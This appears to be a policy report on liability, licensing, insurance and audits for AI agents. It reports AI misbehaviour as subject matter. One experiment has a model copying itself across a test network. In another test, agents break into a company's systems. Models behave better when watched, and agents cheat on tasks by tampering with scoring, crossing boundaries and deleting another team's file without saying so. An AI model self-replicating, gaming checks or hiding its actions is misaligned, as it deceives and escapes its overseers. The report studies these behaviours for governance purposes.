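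The British rule on payment would work well for AI agents. If the Lisbon firm had to insure its agent on the same terms, the guesthouse owner could claim directly from the firm's insurer without proving that anyone was negligent. The insurer could then argue with the developer about who was at fault. But the 2018 Act covers only death, injury and property damage. A version for agents would have to cover corrupted data and lost trade to help the guesthouse owner much.

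The developer of an AI agent is the obvious equivalent of the company answerable for a self-driving car's driving, but only up to a point. A car company decides where its software may drive, whereas the developer of a general-purpose agent often doesn't know which servers its customers have connected it to. The firm that gives the agent access to those servers would need to share the responsibility. For the same reason, a user's immunity should probably depend on staying within the uses the developer approved.

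Nuclear power is a better model for the companies that train the most advanced systems, since there are few enough of them to inspect. However, a large bill is easier to spread across 95 reactors than across five developers. To match the $15 billion second layer of nuclear coverage, each developer would have to promise $3 billion. Developers might also have to pay just as the accident had scared off their investors, whereas reactor operators would still have income from selling electricity.

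Trout expects AI insurers, who have few past claims to go on, to study how accidents might happen, as nuclear insurers do. Nuclear engineers can work out how each valve in a reactor design might fail, but nobody can do that with a neural network, so this method would give AI insurers a much rougher estimate. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, because they invest more boldly. A premium would make them pay for those risks.

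Copying causes the most difficulty. A reactor can be identified by its location and a car by its number plate, but the same model can run in thousands of places under different names. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article that proposed the A-corp predicts billions of agents and sums up the legal problem as "Which AI did it?" An agent might even copy itself without permission. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The number of copies an owner declares on a licence application may therefore not stay accurate. However, the researchers had made the break-in trivially easy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could spread through a well-defended network.

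Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An insurance scheme for AI agents would need a similar body, because the agents hardest to trace are also likely to be uninsured.

### Licensing companies and models

The most far-reaching American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit some systems and license others. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026.

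The ban covers two types of system. The first is a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second is defined by comparison with human abilities, and accounts of that definition differ. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold, covering a system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models arguably meet this lower threshold, so the final wording could determine whether the ban applies to them.

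The licensing part applies to "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, leading models passed that figure in 2023. Development of such systems would stop immediately and resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written clear rules. A developer would then need three things:

1. A charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI.
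2. A plan, submitted to the department before development began.
3. Final approval before releasing the system to the public.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is the source for the requirements for plans and final approval. It also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan is much less strict about self-modification, describing it as a warning sign to watch for. Researchers have often seen current models deceive people in tests, so a complete ban on systems that can deceive could cover most of the industry's products.

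The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary does not include an insurance requirement, so anyone harmed by an approved system would still depend on ordinary liability law and the developer's remaining money.

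The 10²⁵ threshold, like a threshold based on autonomy, does not depend on an agent's permissions. A model below the threshold would need no approval, even if it controlled a hospital's servers.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach. Opponents of strict limits argue that China would carry on while the United States paused. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The bill would have the new department pursue international agreements, but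 the American pause would start without waiting for them.

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a lighter approach. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent body that would check the safety of leading AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms under the SEC's authority and is funded by them.

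AI companies wanted more predictable oversight. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan. Under it, independent technical experts paid by the industry would review models and work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan.

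When Claims Journal reported on the administration's plan, Trump had not yet reviewed it. Nobody had settled what the tests would be, who would pay for the body or exactly what the SEC would do. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was already arguing that the push for government approval of models was helping Chinese competitors.

American brokers must hold a minimum amount of capital, and most FINRA members must carry a bond that protects against theft by their own staff. An AI version of FINRA could similarly require liability insurance as a condition of doing business, but neither Bessent's plan nor Hassabis's, as reported, includes it.

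Other proposals in Congress would not license developers. A discussion draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan would have a centre at the Department of Commerce, with a budget of $100 million a year, license the independent organisations that verify AI companies' work. The Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Common Dreams, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely.

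### Licensing deployments and individual agents

A licence for a model covers thousands of uses that the authority has never seen. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would license each use separately. The application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the humans overseeing it, its shutdown controls and its purpose. The system would then receive a score from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities: risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). In its simplest form, the rule for approval is:

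min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Here τ is the pass mark, which depends on the country and the type of work and can differ between the five qualities. Suppose it is 70 for all five, and a hospital's agent scores 90, 85, 80, 55 and 88. The agent fails because of its 55 for control, however high its other scores are. For dangerous uses, Saparning also accounts for uncertainty. A score of 74 would fail if the testers could only place the true score between 68 and 80.

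An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and any conditions, such as a human veto. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious accident, or if the system's behaviour changes. Hospitals and insurers could check the certificate automatically.

Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that a dangerous system would score high and pass more easily. The rule makes sense only if the scales for risk and effects on third parties are reversed. Justifying a score of, say, 74 for alignment with human goals is a harder problem. The formula gives a precise result, but that result is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Insurers could use the scores to set premiums, but the scheme doesn't require insurance, so an uninsured system could still pass.

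Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing because it identifies an agent without judging whether it is safe. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that lawmakers should build such infrastructure as well as set substantive rules, and discusses registers for advanced models and autonomous agents. The EU AI Act includes a register of certain high-risk systems, but Blycha and colleagues point out that the register probably omits most agents and does nothing to control those it includes.

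Blycha and colleagues propose that companies and platforms refuse to deal with unregistered agents. A rogue copy of an agent could still break into computers, but it would have trouble buying computing power or selling its work. These refusals would become more effective as more businesses joined, so Blycha and colleagues want registration to begin before unregistered agents are widespread.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, adds money to the register. He proposes three tiers:

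- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also records such things as what the agent does, who is responsible for it, what data it can use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer gets some legal protection.
- Full registration requires a surety bond and an agreed way of settling disputes.

A surety bond guarantees payment up to a fixed amount if the person who took it out fails to meet an obligation. In Werbach's scheme, a program on a blockchain would handle the bond, which could make payment quick. If the Lisbon firm had posted a $50,000 bond, the guesthouse owner would have known there was money to claim, but the bond would have covered only a tiny fraction of a hospital group's $50 million in damage. Werbach hopes the information in the register would let a private insurance market develop without government mandates. But the deployers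 with the worst agents and the least money have the least reason to sign up.

ETHOS, the blockchain scheme from Chaffer and colleagues, goes further and would tie insurance requirements to an agent's risk. Its discussion of liability suggests that high-risk agents, such as those used in healthcare, would have to be registered as legal entities, carry insurance and undergo frequent audits. Moderate-risk agents would need insurance and periodic audits, while insurance would be optional for minimal-risk agents, though the scheme's main list of risk tiers doesn't mention insurance. Premiums would be lower for safer systems. Consumers could also insure their own assistants, for instance against a large payment made by mistake.

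Together with the votes on high-risk agents and the automatic suspensions, this would fully combine licensing with insurance. But it relies on a worldwide registry that doesn't exist and whose decisions no court is required to enforce. Chaffer and colleagues offer the idea of legal entities for discussion rather than immediate use, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework.

Delaware's proposal for autonomous companies, described by Fortune, is similar to licensing with insurance, but it would require capital instead of insurance, so no insurer would examine the agent first.

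| Proposal | What needs permission | Financial requirement | Joins licence and insurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Companies and advanced models | None in the sponsors' summary | No |
| FINRA-like body | Possibly leading models; undecided | None reported | No |
| Saparning | Each deployment | None in the approval rule | No, though insurers could use the scores |
| Werbach | Nothing; registration is voluntary | Bond at the top tier | Partly |
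| Delaware proposal | Each autonomous company | Minimum capital | Partly |
| Chaffer and colleagues | High-risk agents | Compulsory insurance for moderate and high risk | Yes, but without a state to enforce it |
| Trout | Nothing specific | Compulsory insurance for catastrophes | No, insurance only |

The proposals with legal power therefore leave out insurance, while the one that fully combines it with licensing lacks such power. A clause requiring proof of cover would be simple to add to a licensing bill, but it might be difficult to find an insurer willing to provide the cover.

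### Constitutional and administrative limits

In the United States, a company denied permission to release a model could argue that the government was restricting its speech. Mark and Scher take this argument seriously but doubt that it would defeat a well-drafted law. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because these are instructions to a machine.

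The main precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic. The courts sided with him, but largely because he was using the code to communicate with other researchers. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and later judges have considered how much a program expresses ideas and how much it simply does a job. An agent that installs programs on a server is mostly doing a job, so rules about that should be easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may write.

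Even if a court treated a model as speech, the government could sometimes require prior approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt access to a court. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme for AI models to survive if it has similar safeguards. They are less optimistic about secrecy rules for AI research, because courts would presume a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This presumption could be a problem for the Sanders and Casar bill if "development" includes publishing new methods.

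Administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't make a decision of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly given it that power. The president therefore couldn't simply tell an existing agency to license AI models. The Sanders and Casar bill would meet this requirement if it passed, because Congress itself would create the department and its powers.

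An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would need more careful design. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body can't make the final decision on who stays in business. A similar AI regulator might have to wait for a federal agency's review before stopping a dangerous model, when even a few days' delay could matter.

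Suspending a licence raises a similar problem for public agencies. Once a company has a right to operate, the government generally has to give it notice and a hearing before taking that right away, although it can act first in an emergency. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what right a licence gives and when that right begins. A licence that ends automatically when the insurance lapses would leave fewer grounds for dispute.

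### Slow rules and entrenched incumbents

Mark and Scher consider slow American rulemaking the greatest difficulty for AI licensing. An agency normally has to publish a draft, consider the public's comments and defend the result in court. Britain has also moved slowly. It passed its first law on insuring self-driving cars in 2018 and expected to have full authorisation working in 2027, even though the technology has a single, fairly well-defined task.

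The statute could set the procedure and leave the technical tests to a body that can change them quickly, which is much of the appeal of the FINRA model. Insurers can also change their conditions each time they renew a policy, without waiting for a regulator. But both approaches leave important decisions to private organisations, and the industry would fund the FINRA-style body. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead stop development until the rules are ready. This would prevent development without rules, but every delay in staffing the department would prolong the pause.

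Licences may also protect the companies that already have them from competition. A large developer can afford lawyers, safety staff and a premium of hundreds of millions of dollars, while a start-up may not be able to afford any of these. If established companies help to write the standards, they may choose ones that they already meet.

Trout responds by citing research suggesting that the market for advanced models will end up with a few dominant companies anyway, and by arguing that spreading the risk among all developers would keep premiums down. The first answer is reasonable for companies that spend billions on training, but not for the thousands of small firms that build agents on other companies' models, because licensing could reduce the strong competition among them. If each of these firms had to go through a nuclear-style application, many would give up or ignore the law. A standard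 insurance policy, as easy to buy as car insurance, would be more realistic for them, with a full licence required only for the most dangerous permissions.

### No agreed test for safe enough

A licence requires a pass mark, and nobody has one for a general-purpose agent. Saparning leaves the pass mark, τ, to each country, the Sanders and Casar bill leaves the rules to the new department, and the July plan hadn't settled what the tests would be. Insurance doesn't solve this, because a policy shows only that somebody will pay for an accident up to a certain amount. An insurer may cover a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough.

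Mark and Scher would require the developer to make a case that its model was safe before starting work on it. Regulators already use this approach for drugs and aircraft. It gives the authority something definite to examine, but the authority still has to decide whether the case is good enough. That is harder for an AI model than for a drug, because a drug trial measures the effect of one product on one disease.

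The British test for self-driving cars suggests a more manageable approach, comparing the agent with a competent person doing the same job. An authority could ask whether an agent that installs software causes outages more often than a careful engineer does. The authority would need good records of human mistakes, which many professions don't keep. An average could also hide a rare disaster, because an agent might make fewer mistakes than the engineer but repeat its worst one on ten thousand servers at once. The authority would therefore have to limit how many servers one agent could reach, as well as how often it failed.

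## Market evidence: what insurers will and will not cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. The Lisbon firm probably has several policies already. General liability covers injury and property damage to outsiders, professional liability (also called errors and omissions) covers mistakes in the firm's work, and cyber insurance covers computer break-ins and lost data. Perhaps none of them mentions AI. Whether any of them would pay for the guesthouse's website crash depends on wording that insurers began to rewrite in 2025.

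### Silent cover

Cover is "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. That figure can only be rough, because many insurers don't ask their customers about AI. The paper's 37 authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells dedicated cover for agents and so benefits if silent cover looks dangerous.

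An insurer may refuse to pay even if the policy doesn't mention AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a February 2026 Delaware ruling that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. If a cyber policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does. The firm using the agent and the developer may also blame each other, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that disputes over which policy should cover the loss are likely.

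### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Its first exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy.

| Wording | Type of policy | What it removes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI | January 2026 |
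| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury | January 2026 |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | January 2026 |
| W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI | 2025 |
| ISO wording for agentic AI | Not settled | Not settled | Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting this |

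Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces ISO's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content, including code. The Lisbon agent qualifies because it wrote the expenses program. But ISO's new exclusions would make little difference to the guesthouse owner, because ISO had already removed most digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s. Her claim would more likely fall under the firm's professional or cyber policy.

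Berkley's wording could therefore hurt her more. Allen points out that it applies even if AI involvement is only alleged, so a defendant could lose its cover because a claimant mentions AI in a complaint. Some cyber and professional policies still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. Others have added explicit cover. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate unless the new wording had reached only a small share of policies by March 2026.

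### Filings, contracts and claims

Most of the evidence that insurers are retreating from AI coverage comes from filings, in which an insurer asks a state regulator for permission to use an exclusion. By Allen's count, more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

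Regulators rarely reject insurers' filings. Allen writes that they have approved more than 80% of requests, whereas Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%. By Independent Agent's figures, more than half of the filings were neither approved nor rejected, so many may still have been pending.

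It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover. In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly, although she thinks competition may deter some from the broadest wording. In October 2026, John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

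Claims provide the least evidence. As of July 2026, no leading court case showed how judges would interpret the exclusions. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, but the survey doesn't show whether insurers paid for those losses.

Insurers justify the exclusions partly by pointing to AI lawsuits, which rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few of these suits seem to involve agents. Most have been about intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or what companies told their investors. The exclusions therefore reflect insurers' worry about generative AI in general more than their experience with damage caused by agents.

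Allen also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. The number of exclusions overstates the gap in coverage, because nobody expects every type of policy to cover every risk. A firm that can insure against a biased hiring tool under its employment policy doesn't need its cyber policy to cover the same thing.

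### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover that names AI explicitly.

| Insurer | When it pays | Highest limit reported | Condition of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Measured performance falls below an agreed level | None reported | Insurer and customer agree on a measure and a target |
| Armilla | AI underperforms, gives false information or breaks regulations | $25 million | None reported |
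| Testudo | Someone brings a claim over AI output during the policy period | None reported | No invasive audit; excludes developers |
| AXA XL (added to cyber policies) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | None reported | Customer must develop or deploy its own model |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | $50 million | Certification and quarterly tests |

Munich Re's approach works best for a narrow, repetitive job. Suppose the insurer and a bank agree that a mortgage-screening tool should misjudge no more than 2% of applications. If the rate rises to 5%, the policy pays out, and nobody has to prove carelessness. An error rate would be much less useful for the Lisbon agent, because it might complete 999 tasks correctly and then overwrite the customer database, for an error rate of only 0.1%.

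Testudo's policy seems to fit the Lisbon firm better. It covers a third party's financial loss from errors in AI output, and Testudo wants customers that use other companies' AI. But Testudo turns away businesses that customise a model to build their own AI product. AXA XL does roughly the opposite, excluding firms that only use a service such as ChatGPT. A company that does both might need two policies, and could have to argue with two insurers over which system caused the damage.

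Prices are mostly private. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. For catastrophe cover, insurers mentioned rates of 6–10% of the limit to Trout. Neither figure is a market price. Few companies seem to have bought AI policies so far, according to an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) with Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells evidence to insurers.

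### AIUC-1: certification before cover

AIUC combines an audit with an insurance policy. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for companies that use agents (Fortune (2025)). Its standard, AIUC-1, works in three steps:

1. A third party checks the agent against a list of safety and reliability requirements, known as controls.
2. If the agent qualifies for a certificate, AIUC can offer the company insurance.
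3. Third parties test the agent again every quarter.

One control, B006, requires the company to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that B006 leaves the method to the company. The Lisbon firm could simply instruct the agent never to install software without permission. That would be a weak safeguard, because the agent might misinterpret the instruction.

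Joshi and colleagues have built stronger software, which intercepts each action before it happens and works out who wants to do what to which resource. It refuses the action unless it finds a rule that allows it. Rules can also create duties. For example, an agent that installs software might have to notify the head of security by a deadline, or the system raises an alarm. In early measurements, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. However, the prototype only simulates checking digital signatures on credentials, and the researchers were still working on connecting it to commercial agents.

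Both methods address control B006, so the certificate's usefulness depends on how well the tests distinguish between them. Regular testing matters because companies tend to relax their controls gradually. An agent might need approval for every payment in January and for almost none by April, even though no one decided to give it that much independence.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became a named policyholder in February 2026, so at least one company will accept outside tests in return for cover. There is little evidence in this on whether certification prevents losses. Finding out would require comparing claims for certified and uncertified agents over several years.

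### Cover for the developers

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captive insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, has said the market lacks the capacity developers need.

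Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, although it separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. If the Lisbon firm pays $40,000 a year and the agent does $2 million of damage to its database, the cap would limit the firm's recovery to $40,000. The guesthouse owner never agreed to those terms, so they shouldn't limit a direct claim against OpenAI. But if she sues the firm, it may be unable to pass most of the cost on to OpenAI.

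### Allen's account and his four proposals

Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of American AI, and that they regulate mainly by withdrawing cover. In earlier industries, insurers eventually required customers to take specific precautions in return for a policy, but most have so far only prepared to refuse cover for AI.

He explains the retreat with nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI fails three of them. Allen describes these as the largest possible loss, the average loss and unequal information between insurer and customer, though his summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average. Average losses are certainly hard to estimate when cases range from a few hundred dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's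 settlement. Allen has four proposals:

1. **An incident database.** The federal standards agency, NIST, would collect anonymous reports from companies and offer some legal protection in return, as the American aviation system does for pilots who report near misses. Companies in healthcare and critical infrastructure would have to report severe incidents.
2. **A working group of state and federal officials.** It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London gave its insurers a similar instruction for cyber risk in 2019.
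3. **A federal backstop for catastrophes.** Companies or their insurers would pay first, then an industry pool, and the government only after that, much as with American nuclear power. Congress would define in advance which events count.
4. **Licensed verifiers.** Independent organisations would check AI systems against measurable standards, and their findings would carry legal weight. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers from July 2027.

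The first proposal is the strongest, because insurers, their academic critics and regulators could all use the data. It could also begin without a new law. The fourth needs more caution, partly because Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these verifiers, funded Allen's paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that states would license the verifiers and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being too strict.

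Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, doubt that there is much of a crisis. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. Allen answers that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that his backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right. The second claim is too strong, because a promise of government money can make companies less careful before any disaster happens. Allen acknowledges this danger in the American terrorism insurance scheme.

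He also overstates the similarity between uninsurable and prohibited activities. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, while insurers were preparing exclusions. Many companies will evidently run agents without dedicated cover. That is worse than a ban for people the agents harm, because the agents keep running and there may be no policy to claim on.

### What a compulsory policy would run into

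Insurers offer far less cover than some proposals would require. Trout's plan for a few frontier developers calls for at least $2 billion each, nearly seven times OpenAI's reported cover and 40 times AIUC's highest limit. Even the broader alternative's $100 million is twice AIUC's limit. Several insurers can combine their policies to cover one customer. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover this way by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, but competitors have good reasons not to do so.

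Insurers mostly exclude catastrophic losses. Those that offer explicit cover keep limits in the tens of millions and exclude some shared failures, such as a large outage at the company supplying the model. Shared failures are a serious worry because three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments. Many companies that build agents keep a second supplier's model in reserve, which helps with outages but not with damage already done. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) supported compulsory cover for some uses of AI but warned that losses in the hundreds of billions might be uninsurable.

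There is some evidence that safety affects who can get a policy, but little that it affects the price. AIUC requires certification, and the insurer Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI, but Testudo advertises that it doesn't carry out invasive audits. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums on test results, but this is a proposal, not evidence of how insurers set prices now. Medical malpractice insurance shows what better evidence might look like. American insurers pooled claims data with anaesthetists to develop safer practices, then cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although insurers were not the only cause.

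Agents don't yet produce such useful records. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, where it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Poor logs also make exclusions harder to apply, since an insurer that refuses to cover a loss because a supplier's model was faulty has to show that the model caused it.

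AIUC's index of AI incidents, based on public data, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. But the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm, and the largest losses appear to be growing. Small claims could therefore become cheaper to insure while catastrophes remain almost impossible to cover.

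For now, lawmakers could more realistically require a few million dollars of cover from firms that give agents access to live servers or payment systems. Such a policy could pay for the guesthouse's lost bookings, provided the law made the firm liable and barred insurers from excluding AI. A $2 billion requirement would first need a mutual insurer or a government backstop. Otherwise, developers that couldn't find a policy would be unable to operate, however safe their agents were.

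## Audits in practice: what outside examiners can see and have found

Before offering cover, the Lisbon firm's insurer might want evidence that the agent is safe. An outside examiner could test the underlying model, inspect the developer's safety procedures, or study the agent as the firm has set it up, with its payment card, server access and logs. A good result in one examination is only weak evidence about the other two.

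| What the auditor examines | Main evidence | What this can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its actions in tests, sometimes with its written reasoning | How often it misbehaves in those tests | What it will do with one firm's tools and data |
| The developer's safety procedures | Internal data, documents and interviews | Whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims | Whether a particular customer has set up its agent safely |
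| The deployed agent | Permissions, settings and logs | What the agent can reach and what it has done | What it will do after the next update or change of permissions |

### Testing the model

Model tests are the easiest to repeat. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. METR, a nonprofit, has tested several DeepSeek models this way, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For closed models, METR depends on the developer for access. It takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of the models.

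OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company has used outsiders. Some run their own tests. For GPT-5, these testers received early versions of the model, sometimes without its usual safeguards, and several organisations could read its written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Others review OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the procedure instead. It made some of the changes they suggested and published its reasons for rejecting others. Finally, specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their field and judge how much it would help a novice.

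Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using the model internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that tests of the final version could not have caught this. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

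### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

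| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the developer does not reliably predict a model's rate, since two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

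Cheating on a small task may be a sign of more serious problems. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that the same tendency would matter more in riskier settings. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

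An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as the best model's score. If the Lisbon agent's work resembled that scenario, the average would be badly misleading. The rate also counts a harmless shortcut and a deleted file equally, and it doesn't reflect the permissions a deployer has granted. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what it counted as cheating.

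Cheating by AI models is difficult to count. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions and flag cheating. The institute treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases.

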